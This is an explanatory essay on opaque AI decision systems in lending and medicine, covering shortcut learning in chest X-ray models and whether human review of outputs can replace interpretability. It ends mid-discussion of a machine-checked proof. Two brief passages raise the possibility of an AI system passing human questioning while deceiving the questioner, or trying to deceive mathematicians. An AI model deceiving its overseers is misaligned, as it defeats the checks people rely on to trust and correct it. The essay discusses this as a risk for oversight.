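# Black-box AI decision systems and whether human review of their outputs restores trust

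## What is a black-box decision system, and what does its opacity cost?

A black-box decision system is a computer system that sorts, scores, diagnoses or recommends in a way people cannot follow. Its opacity means that people can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Lenders use black-box systems to score applicants, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and employers to filter job applications. Most are machine-learning models, which apply rules that a training program derived from records of past cases, rather than rules that a person wrote.

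AI is now common in finance, the running example below. In a 2026 survey by the UK's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Not all of that AI is opaque, and the figure covers only the firms that responded.

A common reply to worries about opacity is that it does no harm as long as a person checks each output before it takes effect. To judge that reply, we need to know what opacity takes away, because the check would have to restore it.

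### How a model comes out of data

Suppose a lender wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. A simple model takes three facts about the applicant, multiplies each by a number, and adds up the results (all the figures here are invented):

z = −2 + 3 × (debt ratio) + 0.6 × (late payments) − 0.1 × (years of credit history)

A standard formula then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1:

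chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, two late payments and five years of history has z = −2 + 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance of default. A lender that refuses everyone above 30% would refuse this applicant.

A training program, not the lender, set the numbers 3, 0.6 and −0.1, which engineers call weights. The program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a prediction for a past borrower, compares it with what the borrower did, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose the applicant above was a past borrower who repaid. The prediction was 0.55 and the right answer was 0, so the error is 0.55. The usual rule multiplies the error by the input and by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the product from the weight. The weight for late payments therefore falls by 0.55 × 2 × 0.1 =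 0.11, from 0.6 to 0.49. The program repeats this across many thousands of borrowers until the predictions stop improving. Engineers then test the predictions on past borrowers they kept out of the training.

This kind of model, a logistic regression, is learned from data but is still fairly easy to read. With the original weights, the applicant's two late payments added 1.2 to z. Without them the estimate would have been 27%, under the cut-off, so the late payments were the reason for the refusal in a sense anyone can check. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, gave this readability as a reason for using logistic regression.

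A neural network replaces the single sum with hundreds of intermediate quantities, called units, which feed into further units and eventually produce a score. One unit might be "late payments minus half the years of history, or zero if that is negative". For the applicant with two late payments and five years of history, this unit is zero, so the late payments add nothing to the score through this unit. For someone with two late payments and two years of history, it is 1. The effect of a late payment therefore depends on the length of the applicant's history. One such unit is easy to understand, but a modest network with 1,000 inputs and two layers of 500 units has about 750,000 weights, and each unit in the second layer combines all 500 in the first.

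The builders of that network can print out every weight. They can also trace any decision by redoing the arithmetic, which would take about six weeks at five seconds a multiplication, without sleep. This would confirm that the computer had multiplied correctly, but they still wouldn't know why this combination of weights tracks repayment, whether it would keep doing so in a recession, or which fact about the applicant they should name in the refusal letter. Training rewards only low error, so nothing in the procedure pushes a unit to correspond to an idea people have a word for.

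Different sets of weights can fit a lender's data about equally well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, sent examiners to credit card companies whose scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that, for most of the models reviewed, the examiners found alternatives that used the same learning algorithm, predicted about as well, and appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully. Two models can agree closely on average and still treat particular people differently, so a lender that knows only the average can't tell which model it bought.

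### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

*How the machine thinks*, by the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), gives the standard account of where opacity comes from. It looks at systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, and separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at the scale on which organisations use them. The distinction matters mostly because each source needs a different remedy.

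A lender may choose to keep its formula secret from competitors, or from applicants who would game it. The second motive has some basis. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them look safer without making them so. Disclosure or a confidential audit would remove opacity that comes from secrecy.

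Opacity also affects the firms that run the systems. In the 2024 edition of the UK survey, 46% of firms rated their understanding of the AI they used as partial and 34% as complete. Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm that summarised the results, attributed the incomplete understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers. Dependence on suppliers has grown since, and by 2026 third parties provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as having a high impact (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). Members of the AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank of England runs with industry, said that firms have limited sight of how a supplier designed a model and when its performance changes, and that updates often arrive at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

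Lack of skill is a different obstacle. Even if the lender published the three-input formula above, many applicants and some loan officers would be unable to use it. Training helps, and so does having an expert read the model for them.

Even when a lender has published everything and hired experts, the complexity of its model remains a source of opacity. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model maps inputs to outputs was not tenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails instead. These firms have an interest in lighter validation, but they are surely right on the technical point.

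In *Grounds for trust*, the philosophers of science Durán and Formanek (2018) treat a computation as a justification for its result. They call it opaque relative to a person at a given time if that person lacks access to, and cannot survey, all its steps. To survey a justification is to check it from end to end in a finite time available to that person. They were writing about computer simulations, but the two conditions fit the loan model well. Secrecy denies people access to the steps, while complexity prevents a survey even when they have access. Because opacity is relative to a person, the same scoring model can be transparent to its designer and a black box to the branch manager, while a large enough network is a black box to both.

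### Explanation, trust and trustworthiness

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. If a model were fully interpretable, people could predict and explain its behaviour from its workings. Researchers have not achieved this for large neural networks.

Lipton distinguishes several things people might want from an interpretable model, and argues against treating formulas as interpretable and networks as not. People might want to be able to hold the whole model in mind and step through it in a reasonable time. They might want each part to have an intuitive meaning, or they might want guarantees about the training procedure, such as that it always arrives at the same answer. A formula with thousands of terms is too long to step through, just as a network is. Even a short formula can mislead people about what its parts mean, because each weight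 depends on what else the formula includes. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward. A lender might run a second program that varies an applicant's details, measures how the score changes, and prints "too many late payments" on the refusal letter. That explanation can be useful, but it can also be wrong, because the second program infers the reason from these changes rather than reading it from the model's computation. Lipton observes that human explanations are often no better in this respect, since people give reasons for their decisions without seeing the mechanism in their own heads.

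Trust is people's actual reliance on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. A confident display or a friendly loan officer can raise trust without changing the model, and people may not use an excellent model because they dislike it. The claim that human review "restores trust" could therefore mean that people feel better about the decisions or that the decisions deserve more reliance, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

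People's feeling of trust in a system does not show that it deserves reliance. Lipton says that if trust is only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and interpretability serves no purpose. But people may also want confidence that the model will perform well at the real task, under conditions that differ from the training data. They may also care which cases it gets wrong. If it fails only where a person would too, they lose nothing in expectation by handing over control, but if it fails where a person would have succeeded, human supervision may always be useful. Durán and Formanek hold that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's result if they have grounds outside the computation for thinking the process reliable, such as validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

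### Where the person stands

A checkpoint is a point at which a person, the reviewer, must examine an output before it takes effect. The reviewer has the power to accept, change or reject the output. Some arrangements called human oversight have no checkpoint.

At the loan company, an officer might approve or overturn each recommendation before the applicant hears anything. People often call the officer at such a checkpoint a "human in the loop". The system might instead issue decisions by itself while an officer watches a screen and steps in when something looks wrong. Or a manager might see no individual applications and only compare default rates and refusals across regions once a quarter.

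These people can catch different problems. The officer who approves each case can stop a single bad refusal, but sees applicants one at a time and may never notice that the system refuses nearly everyone from one district. The manager would notice the pattern, but only months later, after those applicants had gone elsewhere. The officer who monitors decisions on a screen can halt a run of errors early, but only if the screen shows some sign of them, and decisions take effect unless the officer objects. A company can combine all these roles, but it cannot sensibly cite the manager's quarterly review as proof that a person examined anyone's application.

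UK financial firms reported that full automation was rare. According to Lewis Silkin, 2% of AI uses in 2024 had fully autonomous decision-making. In 2026, most of the AI agents that firms had deployed (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) still recommended actions and left the decision to people, and Lewis Silkin reports that 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Much therefore depends on what the person deciding can see.

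### The X-ray models that detected the hospital

A well-known example of what can go unnoticed in an opaque model comes from medicine. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on new images, some from the hospitals that supplied the training data and some from elsewhere.

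The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The difference in base rates between the two training hospitals explains much of the drop. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Of the 15,868 pneumonia images from the two hospitals, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai. Knowing only which hospital each image came from was therefore enough to rank patients fairly well. Zech and colleagues found that sorting by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

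Researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right.

A network can detect the hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia at 5% overall in every set. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

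| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the model scored on data from the hospitals where it was trained and the worse it scored on data from Indiana. This is the convincing part of the study because the cohorts were otherwise alike.

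The jointly trained network seems to have relied on signs of both the disease and the hospital, and nobody could have worked out the proportions from its score of 0.931. The common account that it learned the hospital instead of the disease goes a little too far. On Mount Sinai images alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, it still scored 0.805, so it had learned something else too. That may have included signs of the department as well as the lungs, because another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 has a wide margin of error, and the hospitals labeled their images differently.

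Engineers call this shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as a model exploiting a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no causal connection with it. Treatments can also create shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so the drain often accompanies the diagnosis in a training set. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on those without, who are the ones still in need of a diagnosis. When they tested a newer model, MedCLIP, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812), but they still found signs of the shortcut in its internal layers.

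Larger models still contain the information that makes shortcuts possible. In ten large models for tissue images, the medical centre was easier to predict than the type of cancer (*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, 2025). Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 such models by classifying each image according to its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. On their main benchmark, this identified the medical centre with 91% to 100% accuracy, averaged over the centres, and distinguished tumour from normal tissue almost as well. Every model therefore contained both signals, but for the typical image, biology dominated in 13 of the 20 and the medical centre in seven.

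### What opacity costs, and whom

The user of a black-box system, meaning the doctor or loan officer who acts on its output, cannot tell when to doubt it. A radiologist in Indiana who had read of an AUC of 0.931 would have overestimated the system and had no way to see whether it based its score for a given image on the lung or on the corner of the film. Similarly, a loan officer who sees a 55% chance of default is not told whether the applicant resembles those on whom the model does well.

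A model's stated confidence can warn users of possible errors only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the patients to whom it assigns an 80% chance of disease actually have it. When Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's internal layers, all were miscalibrated to some degree, and they were overconfident even on the best-calibrated task. Some of the calibration curves were based on very few positive cases, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but users could not have safely relied on the stated probabilities.

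Opacity harms operators, the organisations that run the systems, in a different way, because they cannot predict how a model will fail in new conditions. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015) in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Those patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept their risk low. An operator who can read such a rule can remove it before anyone relies on it. Tests on past records would not otherwise expose the problem, because the rule is correct in those records.

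Faults are also hard to trace. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to discover that Mount Sinai's emergency department used another manufacturer's machines and stored its pictures with black and white reversed. Their network had 6,963,081 parameters (weights and similar learned numbers), and they said the available methods for identifying which features drove its predictions were inexact. An engineer who finds the faulty line in an ordinary program can change it and leave the rest alone, but retraining a network may shift every weight in it.

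The operator then has to find out whether the repair worked. If a hospital blacks out the metal token, the model could still identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Testing for the shortcut directly requires reliable records of where the clue appears, and those may be missing. Pedersen and colleagues looked closely at five X-rays labelled as showing no drain and found that three of them did show one. If the model comes from a supplier, an unannounced update can invalidate what the operator has learned.

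The most obvious harm is to the people the system judges, who cannot contest the reasons for a decision because they cannot learn them. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and the CFPB examined how car-loan companies using machine-learning models did this. Some of the models had more than a thousand input variables, and the companies had not validated that their procedures for selecting reasons produced accurate ones. An applicant told "too many late payments" may therefore spend a year fixing the wrong problem. Applicants who suspect discrimination are even worse off, because with so many inputs, the lenders themselves had difficulty monitoring whether any variable or combination of variables was a proxy for race or sex.

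Lipton argues that for people to contest a decision, its explanation must rest on claims that could be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. "Your score was too low" meets neither condition. "You missed two payments in March" meets the first, provided the missed payments actually lowered the score.

Opacity also makes it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose a lender buys a model from a supplier, and a loan officer approves the model's recommendation to refuse a sound applicant. If none of them can explain the refusal, each has a fair excuse and the applicant has nobody to hold to account. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out the regulator's view in October 2026. According to Legal 500's summary, firms should know who is accountable, and senior managers should be personally responsible for AI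 systems. This settles whom to blame, but it doesn't help the manager understand the model.

Someone who understood the system could make good most of these losses from its workings. Anything put forward as a substitute for that understanding, a human reviewer included, would have to supply five things by other means:

1. Accuracy. The decisions that take effect have to be right often enough, on the cases the system meets now as well as on past records.
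2. Warning of failure. Users and operators need some sign of which outputs to doubt, early enough to act on it.
3. Correction. Somebody has to be able to put right both the single wrong decision and its cause, and to confirm that the repair held.
4. Reasons. The person affected needs the true grounds of the decision, in a form specific enough to dispute.
5. Accountability. An identifiable person or organisation has to answer for the decision and have the power to change it.

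## Why might checking outputs be enough?

The common reply to worries about opacity is that a person can check each decision before it takes effect. As a formal argument, it goes like this:

1. What matters is stopping bad decisions before they do harm.
2. Someone can judge an output without knowing how the system produced it.
3. A competent person at a checkpoint can judge outputs in this way.
4. Therefore full interpretability is unnecessary.

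A lender could accept this conclusion and still want its engineers to understand parts of the model. The argument is also mainly about accuracy and correcting individual decisions. An applicant who is correctly refused has still lost something if nobody can explain why, so anyone who cares about reasons will deny that stopping bad decisions is all that matters.

People can judge some outputs without knowing how they were produced. If a computer reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, however the computer found them. An estimate that an applicant has a 55% chance of default can't be checked this way. A loan officer can read the applicant's file and form a second opinion, but if it differs from the model's estimate, the officer can't tell from the file which is better.

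The word "can" in the third premise also needs care, because being able to catch errors doesn't mean reviewers always will. A loan officer who can spot a bad refusal may still miss one in the three-hundredth file of the week. Experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers catch errors.

### Validation, case review and questioning

People use "checking outputs" for three different practices, and they often take evidence for one as support for another.

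Validation means testing a system on many cases with known answers. A lender might run its model on 10,000 past borrowers and find that it misjudges 8% of them. The lender then knows roughly how much to rely on the model, but not which future decisions will be wrong.

In case review, a reviewer at a checkpoint assesses the system's output for an individual applicant. At the time of the review, the reviewer needs some way to tell whether that output is good or bad.

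Questioning means probing the system itself. A recruiter might ask a chatbot why it preferred one candidate, then change a detail in the application and see whether the answer changes.

The checkpoint argument needs case review to work. But the best-known philosophical defences of opaque systems are mostly defences of validation.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI by pointing to drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. London holds that whether a treatment works matters more to patients than whether their doctor knows why. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard,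 2022) sets out his argument and disputes it.

The argument goes back to Aristotle, who compared people with experience and people with theory. Someone who knows only from experience that chicken is good for patients will feed the sick better than someone who knows only the theory that lean meat is good for them. Bridge engineers can have both kinds of knowledge because they know nearly all the factors that determine whether a bridge stands. Doctors usually can't, because so much about disease and drugs remains uncertain.

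Treatments based on plausible theories have also hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They had to stop early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. London therefore thinks evidence of results should come before explanations. If hospitals choose a readable model over a more accurate opaque one, they will miss some patients' diagnoses as a result. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some compensating benefit.

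This is a strong argument against banning opaque systems from medicine, but it gives much less support to having a doctor review each output. Confidence in aspirin came from its effects on a great many patients, not from doctors approving each tablet. London wants something similar for AI. Regulators would limit each system to named uses, as they do with drugs, and developers would test it on data from varied settings, run trials against current care that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards. A doctor who approves recommendations one at a time plays almost no part in this validation.

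The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital and every year, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight. London's audits would address this problem only if hospitals repeated them whenever the model or the patient population changed.

### Justified belief without a view inside

Durán and Formanek argued that people can have good grounds for believing an opaque simulation. This idea is called computational reliabilism, and Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*.

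Durán contrasts two accounts of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. On the transparency account, someone must have shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at the output, and the person must have reasons to believe that it arrived there that way. On the reliabilist account, the person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. "True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand. Reliability is a propensity, so it depends on how the algorithm would perform across an appropriate range of cases, not only on its record so far.

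Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán lists three types of reliability indicator:

- **Technical performance.** This covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data, and validation against real cases. Past failures count as well. Poor testing of the software in Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, let through bugs that gave patients overdoses.
- **Computer-based scientific practice.** This is the extent to which the algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of its field.
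- **Social construction of reliability.** Scientists and others debate the outputs, test them, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them.

One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. Its users identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system did well on the technical and scientific indicators because it had a well-tried search method and drew on established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other researchers then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The original team largely accepted the concern, and later laboratory tests supported the drug. Durán thinks the dispute helped make the output believable, because it established for which patients people should believe it.

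Durán concedes that the theory doesn't fully explain how to weigh conflicting indicators. The phrase "most of the time" is a bigger problem for the checkpoint argument. Suppose a lender's model is reliable in Durán's sense and right about 92% of 10,000 applicants. The lender is then justified in believing every output, including the 800 that are wrong. A theory of justified belief can allow this, since people can be justified and mistaken. But the checkpoint exists to find those 800 errors, and the reviewer can't use the theory to identify them.

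### Running the model instead of reading it

In *Trust in AI* (2022), Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, claims that the ability to run a black box at will is necessary and sufficient for evaluating whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither.

Shen treats an AI system as a tool, a function that always returns the same output for the same input (any random numbers it uses count as part of the input). To trust a tool is to expect it to do a particular job. Shen calls the description of that job a trust contract. It specifies the tasks, the kind of data, and what counts as success. Evidence comes in the form of behaviour certificates, each of which pairs some evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves. How far to trust the model is then a matter of probability:

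P(the model succeeds on the contract | the behaviour certificates)

A lender can test whether a model meets its contract without inspecting the model's weights. Suppose the contract allows the model to be wrong about no more than 10% of applicants from a new region. The lender tries it on 50 people there whose repayment history is known, and it gets four wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 2% to 19%, so the lender can't tell whether the model meets the contract. If it gets 80 wrong out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 6% and 10%, which is within the contract's limit.

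Shen ranks people's access to a model on a ladder:

| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they do not know the model exists |
| 1 | See examples of inputs and outputs, and run the model in limited ways |
| 2 | Run the model at will on any task and data |
| 3 | Run it at will and understand its inner workings |

Level 2 is sufficient because a person at that level can collect evidence about any behaviour the contract mentions. Level 3 adds only understanding, which is therefore unnecessary. To argue that people need to run the model, Shen compares it with software. Engineers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones, and nobody can determine what some programs do without running them. This half of the case is weaker, because Shen grants that reading may be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, as with a credit formula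 that has three inputs.

The claim that checking outputs is enough depends on writing down the contract and finding the data to test it, which Shen admits can take enormous effort. Interpretability has an advantage here because it can reveal a failure before anyone has the data to test for it. If engineers learn that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, they can predict errors on pictures of sauce without spoons. Interpretability can also help people who sense that a model is unfair but have not yet defined what kind of unfairness they mean.

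Shen's argument therefore gives good support for output checks by a lender's testing team, provided the supplier lets the team run the model freely. The loan officer is usually on level 1, seeing one output for one applicant. A lender could improve the officer's access fairly cheaply by letting officers change a detail in an application and run it again. Without something like this, the officer has none of the access that makes black-box trust possible on Shen's account.

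### Questioning AI the way people question each other

People rely on each other without seeing inside each other's heads. In an article for Warwick Business School, behavioural scientist Nick Chater and mathematical genomics professor Simon Myers compare this to relying on AI. The human brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and people can't inspect even their own. To judge others, people ask for reasons, pose "what if" questions, and notice when someone's story changes. Chater and Myers suggest checking AI systems in similar ways throughout their use, not only in safety tests before release.

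An AI system's stated reasons may have nothing to do with the computation that produced its answer, but Chater and Myers, like Lipton, point out that human reasons are often no better. Psychologists have found that people confabulate, making up plausible explanations for their choices without realising it. According to Chater and Myers, conversation works anyway because people challenge one another's explanations and compare them with what the speaker said before.

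The reply is only partly convincing. Chater and Myers themselves acknowledge that people expect others to have goals and experiences roughly like their own because they share the same kind of brain, body and evolutionary history. Nobody can assume that of a language model. A colleague who gives bad advice can also lose their reputation or licence. Chater and Myers also warn that a capable system might pass every check of this kind and still be unreliable, or might be trying to deceive the questioner.

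Some ways of questioning an AI system depend less than others on whether its explanations are true. If a recruiter asks a chatbot why it ranked one candidate above another, the answer may be invented. But the recruiter can also swap the names on the two applications and run the ranking again to see whether the names made a difference. This test also works on systems that can't hold a conversation, such as credit-scoring models.

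Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with human minds is a powerful reply to anyone who would reject opaque AI altogether. People already live with the opacity of human minds, but that doesn't mean they should be indifferent to opacity in AI when a more interpretable system is available.

### Good scores on the wrong question

A well-known case seems to show that testing outputs can leave a serious problem in place. A pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The researchers who reported this preferred a somewhat less accurate model they could read, so that they could adjust the weight on asthma by hand.

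London answers that the model was right about what its data could show, which was that patients with asthma died less often given the aggressive care they normally received. It would be a mistake to use that prediction to judge who would be in most danger without care. Correcting the weight on asthma would not make the model fit for this purpose, because treatment affected every other patient's outcome too. If the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London proposes working out which decisions the data can support, validating the system for those decisions, and forbidding other uses.

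Durán reaches a similar diagnosis by a different argument. The model's statistics were sound, but physicians had assumed that it predicted patients' risk if everyone received the same care, so the failure became apparent only when the relevant community judged the output.

London is right that reading the model doesn't fully fix the fault and isn't the only way to find it. But somebody still has to notice that the question is wrong, and a readable rule such as "asthma lowers risk" makes this much easier. The case also gives some support to reviewing outputs, because a doctor who saw "low risk" beside the name of a severely asthmatic patient with pneumonia would have good reason to object. The doctor could do that only because doctors already knew about asthma. A misleading pattern that no doctor had heard of would raise no suspicion, and some errors can't be seen in any single output.

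The other case is a face classifier that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The neural network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954. To test whether it was just memorising photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance. They concluded that the original network had found something real, and announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

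Durán argues that the score gives nobody a justified belief that a particular person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws, social conditions and psychology, and the network had no connection to knowledge of any of these. Transparency would not have solved this problem. Wu and Zhang could have pointed to the facial measurements behind each classification, but justifying an answer with the features that produced it is circular. In Durán's terms, the classifier had some indicators of technical performance but lacked the scientific indicators.

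This is in some tension with Durán's own definition, under which an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. The network would seem to meet that definition if it kept separating the two groups this well on new photographs from every source. Durán can reply that a score on 1,850 photographs is poor evidence of a general propensity, and doubts in a footnote that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set. The random-label test does not remove this doubt, because it shows only that the two sets of photographs differed in some systematic way, which need not have had anything to do with crime.

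Even a genuine score that high would justify much less than it appears to. Roughly 40% of the people in the sample counted as criminals. Suppose police screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals, using a classifier that correctly labels 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. It flags 95 criminals and 495 other people, so 84% of the people it flags are innocent.

A human checkpoint would not have helped much. An officer who received a photograph marked "criminal" could look at the face, but the face contains no evidence for or against the label. To judge the output, the officer would need a criminal record or some other source of information, which would make the classifier pointless. The claim that people can judge outputs without knowing how a system produced them therefore holds only when they have some other way to find out whether the output is right.

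### An accurate model and a healthier patient

Hatherley and colleagues object to a different part of London's case. For an accurate output to improve a patient's health, a doctor has to interpret it, decide whether to believe it, and act, and the patient has to go along with the decision. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse.

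Experts sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after the algorithm has performed well, and they are more likely to do so when they find it opaque. Doctors also differ in what they want from a system. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted it to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. For the second group, knowing why the system had marked an area could be worth more than a small gain in accuracy.

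Hatherley and colleagues also question whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match neural networks, especially on structured data with meaningful features, such as medical records. If Rudin is right, many loan and hiring systems may also lose almost no accuracy by using interpretable models, since they too work largely from structured records. But Hatherley and colleagues don't think post hoc explanations solve the problem. Even a faithful explanation would describe why the model gave an answer without showing that the answer was good, so a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis learns little from a highlighted patch on the scan.

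London has a partial reply, because the proposed trials would measure patients' health as well as the model's accuracy. If patients did better when their doctors used the black box than when they used a readable model, the objection would be much weaker. Hatherley and colleagues noted in 2022 that even the most accurate medical systems still lacked this kind of evidence. They conclude only that interpretable models may produce better outcomes in some cases, and they agree that black boxes could bring large benefits.

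Their objection matters more for human review of outputs than for validation in general, because the quality of a reviewed decision depends on how the reviewer responds to the machine. People may also be less willing to give up understanding for accuracy outside medicine. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were more inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in other settings than in healthcare. London's conclusions may therefore not apply to decisions such as refusing a loan.

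### A proof that nobody had read

The best case for checking outputs comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

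Nobody could have vouched for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by understanding it, because it is far too long for a person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Levent Alpöge spoke of presenting it before having "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called it extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet. Even so, the community that maintains the proof assistant Lean certified it as correct within a day.

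They could do this because of the way Lean works. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results. Consider a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 2 is S(1) and 1 is S(0), and define addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then

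2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

Every equality either applies one of the two rules or replaces a number with its definition. If someone wrote S(2 + 1) = S(2) in the middle, no rule would allow it and the kernel would reject the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has far more steps, but each one has to pass the same sort of test.

Claude's reasoning therefore doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof. All the evidence for the theorem is in the proof itself, and the kernel would treat the same lines the same way whoever wrote them. A sound kernel would reject a false step even if the model had guessed or tried to deceive mathematicians. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, rely on the same fact to verify working software. They translated cryptographic code into Lean and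 had AI systems write proofs that it was correct, and the kernel checked every proof.

People still had to make sure that the kernel had checked the right thing. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions:

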